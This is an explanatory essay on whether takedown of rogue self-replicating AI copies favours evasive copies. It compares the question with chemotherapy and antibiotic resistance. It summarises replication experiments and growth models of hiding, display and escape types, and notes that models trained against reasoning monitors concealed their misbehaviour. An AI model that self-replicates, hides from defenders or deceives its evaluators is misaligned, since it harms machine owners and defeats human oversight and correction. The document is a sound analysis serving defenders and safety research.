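# Do evasive copies of a rogue AI pay a cost that detectable copies can exploit?

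## Self-replicating AI, takedown and the comparison with chemotherapy

A self-replicating AI is an AI system that can set up a working copy of itself on another computer, where the copy can do the same. Developers and security researchers have long treated this ability as a warning sign, because no single shutdown would stop every copy. A *rogue copy* is an instance of an AI system that runs and copies itself without human authorisation.

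If rogue copies spread, the owners of the affected machines, cloud companies, security firms and police would try to remove them. *Takedown* means any action that removes rogue copies or the machines, accounts and money they depend on. A copy that scans a whole network in an hour, or keeps a processor at full load day and night, is easy to notice, while one that works slowly and disguises its traffic may last for months. Defenders find and remove *detectable copies* at a relatively high rate, and *evasive copies* at a lower rate because of how the evasive copies behave or appear.

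Copies that work slowly would seem to spread slowly too. If hiding does slow growth, detectable copies should outgrow evasive ones wherever defenders leave both alone, and might even crowd them out. Cancer researchers have used the same reasoning to argue for gentler chemotherapy. If it applies to AI, defenders who remove every copy they can find may make it easier for the copies they cannot find to spread. Nobody has published a measurement of how much evasion slows the growth of a self-replicating AI, so the argument has to rest on experiments about copying, on theory, and on analogies with malware and living things.

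### What a rogue copy needs

The systems discussed here are large language models working as agents, meaning that software lets the model issue commands to a computer and read the results. The core of a model is its *weights*, the billions of numbers set by training. To act as an agent, the model also needs a program that runs the weights, a *harness* (the software that turns the model's text into commands), and a prompt that sets the task. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a replication as complete only when the new machine has the weights and the harness and its model answers requests.

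The copy also needs a machine with enough memory, usually one with a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models. It can get onto the next machine by breaking in, or by renting it from a cloud company with money it has earned or stolen. RepliBench, a set of tests that Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built at the UK's AI Security Institute, divides the ability to self-replicate into four parts: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, replicating onto new computers, and persisting there for long periods. Evasion belongs mostly to persistence, which researchers have tested far less than copying.

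The companies behind the largest commercial models keep the weights on their own servers, so an agent running on such a model normally cannot copy its own weights to another machine. *Open-weight* models are free for anyone to download, and no company controls where they run. This makes them the obvious candidates for rogue copies, and the three main experiments of 2026 all used them.

### What researchers have shown

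In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether a model could break into a server and install itself there. Each target ran a web application with one easy flaw and no further defences. The agent had to find the flaw, extract a password, log in, transfer the weights and start the model. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a single data-centre GPU, completed every step in 16 of 48 runs (33%), excluding runs in which it refused the task. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81% and GPT-5.4 33%, but both are closed models that were copying the weights of a different Qwen model, so their scores measure skill at installing an AI rather than at self-replication. Scores have still risen quickly, as Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, scored 6%.

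A copy poses little threat if it cannot make another, so Air and colleagues tested whether copies could spread along a chain of four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave one prompt to the agent on the first machine and then left it alone. It broke into the second machine, installed its weights and harness, passed on the original prompt and launched the new copy, which attacked the third machine through a different flaw. The chain reached the fourth machine in 2 hours and 41 minutes. This single success is little evidence of reliability. In the repeated laboratory runs with the larger Qwen model, 19% of attempts succeeded at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third, each against a different kind of flaw.

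The longest test came from the University of Toronto a month later. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm, malware that copies itself from machine to machine, and gave it an open-weight language model to plan its attacks. It studied each target and wrote an attack for it, whereas a conventional worm carries a fixed list of break-in methods. In each of 15 runs, the researchers released the worm from one machine into a sealed virtual network of 33 hosts, including Linux servers, Windows machines and small connected devices, and let it run for seven days without human help. On average, it gained administrator control of 23.1 hosts and started a copy of itself on 20.4 of them, about 62% of the network. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations.

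Only 44% of attempts to take control of a host succeeded, and most of the others failed because the model wrote faulty attack code. These failures did little to hold the worm back, since other copies returned to the same host later and tried something else. Once a copy had control, it launched a successor 88% of the time, helped by installation tools that the researchers had written.

Most of the hosts could not run a language model, so copies on those machines sent their queries to a model elsewhere. In the main runs, that model ran on a pool of GPUs that the researchers supplied. In a separate test, the worm set up its own model on a captured GPU machine in 22 of 32 attempts.

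In the Toronto experiment, the researchers planted at least one flaw in every host and ran no antivirus or active monitoring software. To avoid giving criminals a better weapon, they also deliberately gave the worm no instructions or tools for covering its tracks or reducing its network traffic. Its total of 20 hosts is therefore a result for easily detectable copies that nobody was trying to remove.

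In October 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, studied cheaper hardware. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tested whether household devices could run a self-replicating model. A model with 9 billion parameters (weights) set itself up on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried. They also split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android television boxes costing about $55 each, where it generated 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second. At that speed, a hundred-word answer would take five or six minutes.

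Zhou and Freeman tested replication on eight cloud machines imitating Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model in the test to complete every step, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps individually but made mistakes when doing them in sequence. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They also expect a replicator built on such devices to be slow, with a doubling time of days.

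The test conditions favored copying. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes two limits that Zhou and Freeman acknowledge. The devices had an open port that required no login, which makes the result an upper bound, and the model directing the copying was on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small to hold it. Nolan's *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (2026) reports that Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, called the experiment "engineered to succeed". Kurtzer has a point about this test, but his objection carries less weight against the Palisade chain, in which the agents did break in and each new machine ran its own model.

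In all three cases, however, humans started the system in an environment they controlled and told it to spread, so none of the copies was rogue in the strict sense. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes Zhou and Freeman acknowledging this: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The experiments show that current models can copy themselves, but none tested what happens to a population of copies once someone starts removing them.

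### Selection without a plan

In biology, selection happens when members of a population differ in a trait, offspring tend to inherit that trait, and the trait affects survival or reproduction. The population then shifts towards whichever form does better, whether or not any member intends it. For example, a population of bacteria becomes resistant to an antibiotic because the drug kills the susceptible ones and the next generation descends from the rest.

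Software that copies itself meets the inheritance condition almost perfectly. In the Palisade chain, each machine received the same weights, harness and prompt as the one before. Copies can also pass on notes. Nolan reports that when small models in Anthropic's tests left notes for later copies, success at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. A *variant* is a group of copies that share a trait and pass it on.

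Variation could come from people, who might release several versions with different models or prompts, or from the copies themselves. Guan and colleagues never told their worm to alter its own code, but it sometimes did so to get past a machine's security controls. The worm spreads by installing its code on the next host, so later copies could inherit such an edit.

Takedown would make evasive copies more likely to survive than detectable ones. In an invented example, detectable copies double every three days, and an evasive variant grows a tenth more slowly because it hides (this fraction is called the *cost of evasion*). With no takedown, the detectable copies multiply about 1,000-fold in thirty days and the evasive ones about 500-fold, so the evasive share of the population shrinks. If defenders remove a tenth of the detectable copies each day but only a hundredth of the evasive ones,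 the detectable copies multiply about 43-fold over the same period and the evasive ones about 380-fold. Starting from equal numbers, evasive copies would then outnumber detectable ones by almost nine to one.

Most of the surviving copies would be ones the defenders could not find. Defenders who looked only at the copies they could find would still think they had done fairly well, because they would have cut that group's growth by more than 95%.

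### The comparison with chemotherapy

Oncologists see the same pattern in tumours. A tumour's cells differ from one another, and a few may already tolerate the drug a doctor will prescribe by the time the tumour is found. Some resistant cells pump the drug out through their membranes, which uses energy that sensitive cells can spend on growth. Without the drug, this use of energy can keep resistant cells rare, because they compete for space, oxygen and glucose with sensitive cells that divide faster.

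Conventional chemotherapy gives the largest dose the patient can tolerate, in the hope of killing every cancer cell. If resistant cells survive, they have more space and food because the treatment has killed their competitors. The tumour then grows back from these resistant cells, and the same drug no longer works. Ecologists use the term *competitive release* for the faster growth of a surviving variant after its competitors have gone.

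Some oncologists have concluded that doctors should stop trying to cure a cancer when a cure is out of reach. In *adaptive therapy*, which clinicians have tried in men with advanced prostate cancer, the doctor lowers or pauses the dose once the tumour has shrunk. This leaves enough drug-sensitive cells to hold back the resistant ones, and when the tumour regrows, it consists largely of cells the drug can still kill. The patient still has cancer, but it stays treatable for longer.

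In the comparison with chemotherapy, detectable copies of a rogue AI correspond to drug-sensitive cells, evasive copies to resistant cells, and takedown to the drug. Vulnerable machines, computing time and money correspond to oxygen and glucose. Whether the conclusion applies to AI depends on whether rogue copies share the properties that make it hold in tumours.

### The argument in five premises

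Set out in full, the case for milder takedown has five premises:

1. Rogue copies differ in how evasive they are, and pass this trait on to the copies they make.
2. Takedown removes detectable copies faster than evasive ones.
3. Evasion slows growth, so an evasive variant multiplies more slowly than a detectable one when nobody removes either.
4. Detectable and evasive copies compete: each slows the other's growth by using the same limited resources.
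5. Milder takedown would therefore leave enough detectable copies in place to hold the evasive ones back.

Anyone who accepts all five premises should also accept that defenders will sometimes do better by removing fewer copies than they could. The last premise depends on the other four but does not necessarily follow from them, because the disadvantage of evasion might be too small to matter, or competition might be weak.

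Takedown falls harder on detectable copies only when it starts with finding a copy, for example by searching for suspicious traffic. That method misses quiet copies, so it selects for evasiveness. Closing the open port on a television box shuts out quiet and noisy copies alike, so it gives evasive copies no advantage.

The Toronto experiment measured how fast a worm spreads when it makes no effort to hide and nobody removes it. Repeating the experiment with the same worm on the same 33 hosts, but with concealment added, would give a first estimate of how much hiding slows the spread, at least for that worm on that network.

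The comparison with tumours looks weakest on competition between copies. In the arithmetic above, evasive copies multiplied 380-fold no matter how many detectable copies existed beside them, because nothing in the example was scarce. Sparing detectable copies would therefore have increased the total without slowing the evasive ones. The Toronto worm did run into scarcity. The number of infected hosts rose in a nearly straight line at first, then flattened as the worm neared the limit of the network and only the difficult hosts remained. But that network had only 33 hosts, and a worm might take far longer to run short of hosts among the millions of insecure devices on the internet.

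The Toronto copies cooperated rather than competing like rival cells in a tumor. They reserved targets so that no two would attack the same host, skipped machines that another copy already held, and shared stolen passwords and computing power. But these copies were all of one variant, and the researchers designed them to cooperate. Two variants of separate origin might compete for machines instead. Or an evasive copy might settle unnoticed on a machine that a detectable copy already occupied, in which case the detectable copy would do very little to limit the evasive one's spread.

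Sparing detectable copies has drawbacks even if every premise holds. A spared copy is still a rogue AI running on somebody's machine, and it can continue whatever harm it was doing. If it can rewrite its own code, as the Toronto worm sometimes did, it may also produce an evasive copy.

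## What counts as a cost of evasion

Hiding can take a lot of work without giving detectable copies any advantage. Suppose a criminal spends six months writing software that disguises a copy's network traffic. The finished software is a file that every later copy inherits without further work. If the disguised copies spread as fast as undisguised ones, the undisguised copies gain nothing from the six months spent on the software.

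Detectable copies can exploit a cost of evasion only if it reduces the evasive copies' growth in every generation. If a detectable variant grows at rate r when nobody removes copies and machines are plentiful, an otherwise identical evasive variant grows at r(1 − c), where c is the cost of evasion. With c = 0.1 the evasive variant grows 10% more slowly, and with c = 0 both grow at the same rate. c can also be negative. An evasive copy that leaves its host's processor half idle may crash fewer machines, and so spread faster than a detectable one even when nobody is looking for either.

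Cancer researchers use the same definition. *Spatial structure impacts adaptive therapy by shaping intra-tumoral competition* (Strobl, Gallaher and colleagues, 2022) simulates a tumour as a grid of cells, in which resistant cells try to divide at (1 − cost) times the rate of sensitive ones. The model has separate parameters for how readily the drug kills sensitive cells and how fast all cells die of other causes.

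The risk that defenders catch an evasive rogue copy likewise belongs in its removal rate, not in c. Including it in both would count it twice. It would also make c appear to rise as defenders search harder, when c is supposed to describe how the variants fare once the search stops.

Rerunning the Toronto experiment with concealment added would measure c for that worm, because nothing else about it would change. Comparing an evasive worm with an unrelated detectable one would not isolate c, because the two would also differ in skill. A skill gap like the one between the older and newer Claude models in the Palisade tests would far outweigh a 10% cost of hiding, so a skilful evasive copy could easily outgrow a clumsy detectable one.

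### When takedown favours evasion

Suppose defenders remove detectable copies at a rate d and evasive copies at a lower rate e. Detectable copies then grow at r − d, and evasive copies at r(1 − c) − e. The evasive share of the population rises when r(1 − c) − e is larger than r − d, which simplifies to:

rc < d − e

In words, evasion spreads when the growth it gives up is smaller than the removal it avoids.

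If hiding doesn't slow a copy's growth, the left-hand side is zero, and any takedown that removes detectable copies at a higher rate favours evasion, however mild the takedown is. If hiding does slow growth, takedown favours evasion only above a threshold. Below it, evasive copies grow more slowly overall than detectable ones, because hiding reduces their growth by more than their lower removal rate makes up for.

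With plausible numbers, that threshold is so low that takedowns kept below it barely slow the growth of the detectable population. Suppose a detectable variant doubles every three days, so that r is 0.231 a day, the cost of evasion is 0.1, and defenders remove evasive copies at a tenth of the rate at which they remove detectable ones. Evasive copies start to grow faster than detectable ones once defenders remove about one detectable copy in forty each day. At that rate of removal, the detectable population doubles every 3.4 days instead of every three.

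To stop the detectable population from growing, defenders must remove copies at least as fast as they multiply, so d must be at least r. If d equals r and evasive copies face only a tenth of that removal rate, the two removal rates differ by 0.9r. By the same formula, evasion is then a net advantage unless it reduces a variant's growth rate by more than 90%. Takedown that relies on finding copies and is strong enough to shrink the detectable population will therefore favour evasion at almost any realistic cost.

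So whether takedown favours evasion hardly depends on c, but whether evasion recedes when takedown eases does depend on it. Oncologists who pause a drug are counting on resistance to recede in this way. If c is zero, the evasive share stays where takedown left it, and a pause only lets the number of copies grow.

### Forty-four days out, 299 days back

An invented example shows how the two processes differ. The detectable variant again doubles every three days, and c is again 0.1. The population starts with one evasive copy for every thousand detectable ones. Defenders then remove detectable copies at a rate of 0.2 a day, which eliminates about 18% of them daily, and evasive copies at 0.02 a day.

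Under this pressure the detectable population doubles every 22 days and the evasive one every 3.7 days. Their growth rates differ by 0.2 − 0.02 − 0.023 = 0.157 a day. To reach equal numbers, the evasive copies must grow a thousandfold relative to the detectable ones, which takes ln(1,000) / 0.157, or about 44 days.

Once the defenders stop, the evasive copies' only disadvantage is that hiding slows their growth by 0.023 a day. Dividing 6.91 by 0.023 gives about 300 days for them to fall back to one in a thousand, so six weeks of takedowns would take about ten months to undo.

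The table repeats the calculation for other costs, with everything else unchanged.

| Cost of evasion (c) | Days for evasive copies to go from 1 in 1,000 to equal numbers, with takedown | Days to fall back to 1 in 1,000, without takedown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38 | never |
| 0.1 | 44 | 299 |
| 0.3 | 62 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 107 | 60 |
| 0.8 | never | 37 |

If hiding slows the evasive copies' growth by 10%, it delays their advance during takedown by only six days. Once takedown stops, they retreat only if hiding slows their growth. They retreat faster than they advanced only if it slows their growth by nearly 40% or more, and this particular takedown favours them unless the reduction exceeds 78%.

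Although the evasive copies' share shrinks, their number keeps doubling every 3.3 days as long as machines are plentiful. Over 299 days they would double about ninety times, which no supply of machines could support. In practice both variants would run short of machines long before then, and the outcome would depend on how they compete.

The retreat also depends on some detectable copies surviving. If defenders had removed them all before easing off, the evasive variant's slower growth would not matter, because no other copies would be left to outgrow it.

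### Penalties that make hiding pay

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, the MIT finance researchers Lo and Zhao (2026) reach a similar condition using evolutionary models in which most AI systems are authorised. People decide which systems to deploy and copy, and they cut the replication of any system they judge to be *self-directed*, meaning it spends all its resources on its own replication and none on helping people.

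The size of that cut is the penalty, p. A system that people judge to be self-directed leaves only 1 − p of the offspring it would otherwise have had. People misjudge a fraction q of each kind of system, so some self-directed systems escape the penalty and some helpful ones suffer it.

Lo and Zhao compare four heritable types of AI. The compliant type gives up a fraction k of its growth to help people. The display type stays self-directed but gives up some growth to look compliant, and the escape type gives up some to replicate through channels that people do not control. Both avoid the penalty entirely. The table gives each type's growth factor (offspring per copy per generation) as a fraction of an unpenalised self-directed copy's. It uses k = 0.10, q = 0.10, a display cost of 0.15 and an escape cost of 0.20.

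| Type | Growth factor | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 0.3 | Penalty 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | 1 − (1 − q)p | **0.910** | 0.730 | 0.190 |
| Compliant | (1 − k)(1 − qp) | 0.891 | **0.873** | 0.819 |
| Display | 1 − display cost | 0.850 | 0.850 | **0.850** |
| Escape | 1 − escape cost | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

The type with the highest growth factor takes over. When the penalty is light, this is the openly self-directed type. People catch it nine times in ten, but each punishment is so small that it slows its growth less than helping people would. When the penalty is moderate, the compliant type takes over. When it is severe, the display type takes over, and the population comes to look helpful without being helpful.

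The paper's Proposition 7 gives the exact limits on the penalty p. Compliance outgrows self-direction when p is greater than k / (1 − 2q + kq), and it outgrows both display and escape when p is less than (h − k) / (q(1 − k)), where h is the lower of the display and escape costs. With the numbers in the table, compliance outgrows all three for penalties between about 0.12 and 0.56. If the lower limit is above the upper one, no penalty achieves this.

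The upper limit on penalties exists only because people sometimes punish compliant systems by mistake. As penalties rise, these mistakes hurt compliant systems more, until they do worse than systems that hide. If people never misjudged a compliant system (q = 0), it would lose nothing when penalties rose and would beat the display and escape types at any penalty, provided that helping costs less than hiding.

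For a rogue copy there is no compliant option, since it operates without authorisation whatever it does. The comparison that matters is between operating openly and hiding. Escape beats open self-direction when 1 − escape cost is greater than 1 − (1 − q)p, which simplifies to:

escape cost < (1 − error rate) × penalty

The right-hand side is the share of offspring an openly self-directed copy can expect to lose, and the escape type loses none. The condition is the same as the earlier one, rc < d − e, but counted in generations instead of days and with the removal rate for evasive copies set to zero. With the paper's numbers, escape beats open self-direction once the penalty passes 0.22, and display does at 0.17. When compliance is available, display does not win until the penalty reaches 0.56, so removing that option lets hiding win at a much lower penalty.

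Lo and Zhao also prove a general version of the calculation behind the 44 and 299 days. When the faster-growing type starts out rare, its expected time to catch up is at least the logarithm of its initial disadvantage, divided by its growth advantage. Small advantages can therefore take a long time to show. In their simulations of what happens after human control ends, the population took a median of 600 to 2,200 AI generations to settle near the behaviour that the new conditions favoured. But small costs also compound. In another example, helping people costs 5% per generation and no longer brings any benefit, and after fifty generations the helpful type has fallen to about 8% of its former abundance relative to its rivals.

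The model has no limit on resources, so each type's growth factor is the same however many rivals it has. In the model, compliant copies and openly self-directed copies can therefore outgrow escaped ones but cannot crowd them out.

The costs of 0.15 and 0.20 are also assumptions that Lo and Zhao chose for illustration, and they describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. They cite evidence that AI systems hide under pressure. For example, when researchers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, strong training pressure led the models to conceal the misbehaviour instead of abandoning it. This shows that the display type is realistic, but it doesn't measure the cost of hiding.

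### When deceiving people costs nothing

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, describes a case in which evasion has no cost. In this model, AI programs design their own successors, and people decide how much computing power each program's successors receive. Each program has a level of genuine capability and a level of skill at deceiving its evaluators. Successors inherit the two levels independently of each other, and the computing power a program earns for them is the sum of what each level contributes.

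Harris proves that selection drives both capability and deception to their maximum when a program's success is the sum of the two. The proof assumes that success has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, one that only ever reproduces itself unchanged. Under these assumptions, the most successful lineages eventually take over, and success is highest when capability and deception are both at their peak. Without locked copies, success can decline over time, because a program may design successors worse than itself.

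Rogue copies would meet the locking requirement almost automatically, because they spread by copying the same files. Other parts of the model fit them less well, because nobody would be allocating computing power to a rogue copy, and the programs in the model cannot communicate or adjust to what people do.

The result still depends on Harris's assumption that deception takes nothing away from capability. This corresponds to c = 0, where any selective takedown favours evasion. In the model, any reward for deception, however small, is enough for it to spread, and nothing would make it decline if evaluators stopped rewarding it. If deceiving people instead used up resources that a program could have spent on capability, deception would spread only where its reward outweighed the lost capability, and would decline once the reward ended.

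Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement. Programs might still find ways to cheat on the tests, but being good at fooling people would no longer help them. Similarly, closing an open port removes the reward for hiding.

### How often resistance is costly in living cells

These models assume a cost, but biologists have measured it many times for drug resistance. *The fitness costs of antibiotic resistance mutations* (Melnyk, Wong and Kassen, 2014) compiles results for 179 mutations across eight species of bacteria and 16 antibiotics. Researchers had grown each resistant strain alongside an otherwise identical sensitive one, with no antibiotic present. The resistant strains had an average fitness of 0.880 relative to the sensitive strains, a cost of about 12%.

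That is close to the c = 0.1 of the invented example, but the costs varied widely. Mutations that gave resistance to fusidic acid showed no clear cost on average, although the survey included only four. Strains resistant to trimethoprim did better than sensitive ones even without the drug. Mutations that gave stronger resistance tended to have higher costs, and the strength of resistance accounted for 23% of the variation in fitness.

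If AI follows the same pattern, evasiveness will be a matter of degree, and a copy that hides better will usually grow more slowly. Heavier takedown would then favour copies that hide better and grow more slowly. This would help defenders a little, but the argument is only an analogy.

The fitness cost of resistance also depends on how an organism acquires it. *The genetic basis of the fitness costs of antimicrobial resistance* (Vogwill and MacLean, 2014) found that mutations in a bacterium's own chromosome reduce fitness more on average than resistance carried on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. *The fitness cost of horizontally transferred and mutational antimicrobial resistance* (Vanacker, Lenuzza and Rasigade, 2023) combined 46 studies of the gut bacterium *E. coli* and likewise found a smaller cost when the resistance came from transferable genes.

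A plasmid is like a ready-made tool added to a system that otherwise works as before. A copy that installed a separate program to disguise its traffic might likewise lose less fitness than one that changed how its model behaves. But Vogwill and MacLean also found that plasmids reduce fitness more when they protect against more kinds of antibiotic, so an all-purpose disguise might still reduce a copy's fitness substantially.

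Costs of a few per cent are hard to detect. The review *Insights into durability against resistance from the antibiotic nitrofurantoin* describes a study in which resistant bacteria from patients grew 2–10% more slowly than sensitive ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. An earlier study found that resistant bacteria grew 6% more slowly on average. In the example above, a 6% cost would lengthen the evasive copies' retreat from 299 days to almost 500. An experiment on AI could easily miss a cost of that size, and a defender might give up before it took effect.

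Hospitals and health systems have deliberately cut their use of particular drugs, which provides a direct test of whether bacterial resistance recedes when the pressure eases. Melnyk and colleagues describe mixed results. In some clinical studies resistant bacteria became rarer, in others they stayed common, and in one they increased. Across whole populations, cutting the use of a drug often reduces resistance but rarely eliminates it. Most of the resistance mutations in their survey were costly, so they doubt that resistance usually persists because it has no cost. They think it more likely that resistance genes sit beside other genes the bacteria need, or that later mutations remove the cost.

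### Tumours with a cost, without one, and with an advantage

The argument about AI borrows from cancer treatment, so the evidence from cancer cells matters most. *A Systematic Review of Evidence for the Cost of Therapeutic Resistance* (Kane, Mestas and colleagues, 2025) covers 47 experiments in which researchers grew resistant and sensitive cancer cells together without treatment. The resistant cells lost in 32 experiments (68%), won in 13 and tied in two.

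So the assumption behind adaptive therapy holds in just over two-thirds of cases. Resistance was costly in all seven experiments on blood cancers and in 13 of 16 on reproductive cancers, but in only three of eight on digestive cancers.

How the cells resisted the drug also mattered. Cells that had altered the protein the drug attacks lost in every case, while cells that had rewired their metabolism were at a disadvantage in only two of six experiments. In one of the others, liver cancer cells had survived the drug oxaliplatin by changing how they process fats, which also made them grow faster without it. An evasive AI with a similar advantage would keep spreading after takedown stopped. A technique that uses less computing power might provide such an advantage, since it could make a copy both harder to detect and cheaper to run.

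In some cases it is uncertain whether resistance carries a cost. Thomas, Cisneros and colleagues (2022), in *In Silico Investigations of Multi-Drug Adaptive Therapy Protocols*, cite experiments in which ordinary breast cancer cells outcompeted cells resistant to the drug doxorubicin within a few generations. Kane and colleagues found that doxorubicin-resistant breast cancer cells lost to ordinary cells in one study and outcompeted them in another. Soyano, Brady-Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Eco-Evolutionary Thinking in Metastatic Breast Cancer*, say that resistance "often, but not universally" carries a cost, and that some common mutations may carry almost none. They add that competitive release is still a hypothesis in that disease, even though it is the main reason for treating less aggressively.

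Kane and colleagues also give an indirect argument that resistance usually has a cost. When doctors first find a tumour, resistant cells are often present but very rare. Tumours are so large and mutate so fast that resistant cells must have arisen many times. If resistance were an advantage without treatment, some of these cells should already have become common.

Defenders could apply the same reasoning to AI. If evasive copies stayed rare through a long period when nobody removed any copies, that would suggest hiding has a cost. Defenders would have to rule out that the evasive variant was simply new, and they would need a way to count copies that are hard to find.

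### Growing alone and growing together

A growth test like the one proposed for the Toronto worm would release each variant separately. In living cells, such tests do not always predict which variant wins when variants share the same space. Melnyk and colleagues found no correlation between growth rate and success in competition across 35 mutations for which researchers had measured both.

Some treatment-resistant cancer cells are at a disadvantage only when they grow alongside sensitive cells. One line of prostate cancer cells that had become resistant to radiotherapy grew faster than sensitive cells when the two were kept apart, but lost to them when they were mixed. Breast cancer cells resistant to the drug ribociclib grew about as fast as sensitive ones in isolation, but in a mixed culture they released a hormone that helped the sensitive cells grow, and so lost to them.

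The two kinds of test can also agree. Bacevic, Noble and colleagues (2017), in *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy*, bred colorectal cancer cells that could survive a drug designed to stop them dividing. Without the drug, the resistant cells were 5–10% less fit than sensitive ones. In one set of month-long competitions, they lost ground about as fast as predicted from the growth rates of the two cell types grown separately.

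Even this result depended on timing. Resistant cells that had just come off the drug outgrew the sensitive ones at first and fell behind only later, apparently because they had become dependent on the drug. In a short experiment, resistance would have looked like an advantage. Resistant cells kept for six months without the drug, and without sensitive cells to outgrow them, stayed as resistant as before. An evasive variant alone on a network would likewise have no detectable copies to outgrow it.

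The supply of resources can also reverse the result. In *Adaptive Therapy Exploits Fitness Deficits in Chemotherapy-Resistant Ovarian Cancer*, resistant ovarian cancer cells steadily outgrew sensitive ones in a rich growth medium, whatever the starting mix, but had reduced fitness when resources were low. Kane and colleagues found only five experiments that restricted resources. In three, resistant cells that won in rich conditions lost in poor ones, while the other two still showed no sign of a cost.

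A limitation of c is that it describes growth when resources are plentiful, whereas detectable copies can hold evasive ones back only when machines are scarce. A method of hiding that doesn't slow growth on an empty network might slow it considerably on a crowded one. For example, a copy that waits a day before attacking each new target loses little if there are always more targets, but if other copies are after the same machines, it may find them already taken. A useful experiment would therefore release both variants together as well as separately, and keep running after the network had begun to fill up.

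## Reduced activity and the growth it gives up

A rogue copy can attract less attention by doing less. It might search for new machines a few hours a day instead of around the clock, or leave most of its host's processor free. In *Darwin's LLMs*, the blogger bturtel suggests that natural selection could favour escaped AI systems that use few resources and copy themselves slowly, because they are less likely to prompt an investigation.

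Reduced activity has the most obvious drawback of any form of evasion. Breaking into machines and earning money to rent them both take work, so a copy that works half as much should spread about half as fast. It is much harder to tell how much longer the copy would last.

### When doing less pays

Let a be a copy's activity as a share of its maximum, so a = 0.5 means half activity. If growth is proportional to activity, the copy grows at rate ra when nobody removes copies, where r is the growth rate at full activity. Its cost of evasion is the share of growth it gives up, 1 − a. At half activity this cost is 0.5, about four times the average cost of antibiotic resistance in the survey by Melnyk and colleagues.

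The benefit depends on how the risk of removal changes with activity. Suppose the two are proportional, so that a copy doing half as much is half as likely to be caught on any given day. If d is the removal rate at full activity, net growth is:

ra − da = a(r − d)

The population grows if r is larger than d and shrinks if d is larger than r, whatever the copies' level of activity. Reducing activity only slows the growth or decline.

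A slower decline can still matter if takedown is temporary. Suppose 10,000 copies would double in number every three days if left alone (r = 0.231), and defenders remove fully active copies at a rate of 0.4 a day for sixty days. At full activity, the expected number of survivors is less than one. At half activity, it is about 63, and their number could grow again once the defenders stopped.

Lying low pays better if the risk of removal falls faster than activity does. Suppose removal rises with the square of activity, so that a copy doing half as much faces only a quarter of the risk. Net growth is then ra − da², which is highest when:

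a = r/(2d)

If this comes to more than 1, full activity is best. Doing less therefore pays only when d is more than half of r.

The table uses r = 0.231 and d = 0.2, the growth and removal rates of the detectable copies in the earlier 44-day example. The last column measures a copy's work in days at full activity.

| Activity (a) | Cost of evasion | Net growth per day | Average days before removal | Work done before removal |
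|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.031 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.061 | 9 | 7 |
| 0.58 | 0.42 | **0.067** | 15 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.045 | 80 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.021 | 500 | 50 |

The best level of activity is about 58% of full activity, at which the population doubles every ten days instead of every 22. The general condition for evasion implies that a copy can reduce its activity to about 16% before it does worse than a fully active one.

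Under takedown, copies at 58% activity do better than fully active copies, but they would take 194 days to grow from one in a thousand to equal numbers. Once takedown stopped, they would fall back to one in a thousand in only 71 days. When hiding reduced activity by only 10%, the decline took far longer than the rise. Detectable copies could therefore most easily outgrow copies that hide by doing much less.

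Takedown alone never eliminates the population in this model, because copies that do almost nothing are very hard to detect. If defenders doubled d to 0.4, fully active copies would die out, but copies at 29% activity would still grow by 0.033 a day. Some copies would also disappear for unrelated reasons, such as owners wiping or replacing their machines. This *turnover* affects copies equally, however active they are. If it removed 4% of copies a day, the population at 29% activity would shrink too.

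### Bacteria that barely grow

Some bacteria survive antibiotics by growing very slowly or not at all. In *Bacterial persistence as a phenotypic switch*, Balaban, Merrin and colleagues (2004) used a microscope to watch *E. coli* cells confined to narrow grooves before, during and after treatment with ampicillin, an antibiotic that mainly kills growing cells. The few survivors, known as *persister cells*, were already in this slow or non-growing state before treatment.

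Persister cells are so rare in ordinary *E. coli* that Balaban and colleagues used mutant strains that produce many more of them. In one strain, the persisters were dormant and took about 14 hours to start growing in fresh food, while the other cells took 40 minutes. Ampicillin killed the other cells on a timescale of 25 minutes and the persisters on a timescale of six hours. In a second strain, the persisters kept dividing, but at about a tenth of the normal rate. In the activity model, the dormant cells have a cost of 1 and the slow ones a cost of about 0.9.

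A population gives up much less growth than this if only a few of its members are dormant. *Antibiotic tolerance and persistence have distinct fitness trade-offs* (Michaux, Ronneau and colleagues, 2022) describes *Salmonella* with a mutation that stopped it making histidine, a nutrient that is scarce inside host cells. The whole population stopped growing there. It survived antibiotics well but multiplied poorly during infection. Populations with only a few dormant cells could also survive treatment, though in much smaller numbers, and were no worse at colonising their host.

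An AI variant could lose similarly little growth. If one copy in a hundred were idle at any time, the variant would lose only about 1% of its growth, even though the idle copies contributed nothing. Detectable copies would then have very little advantage to exploit.

Dormancy can evolve within days. In *Phenotypic-dependent variability and the emergence of tolerance in bacterial populations*, Fridman and colleagues exposed *E. coli* to ampicillin for three, five or eight hours a day. After about ten daily cycles, the survivors waited longer before growing in fresh food, and their average delay roughly matched the length of the daily treatment.

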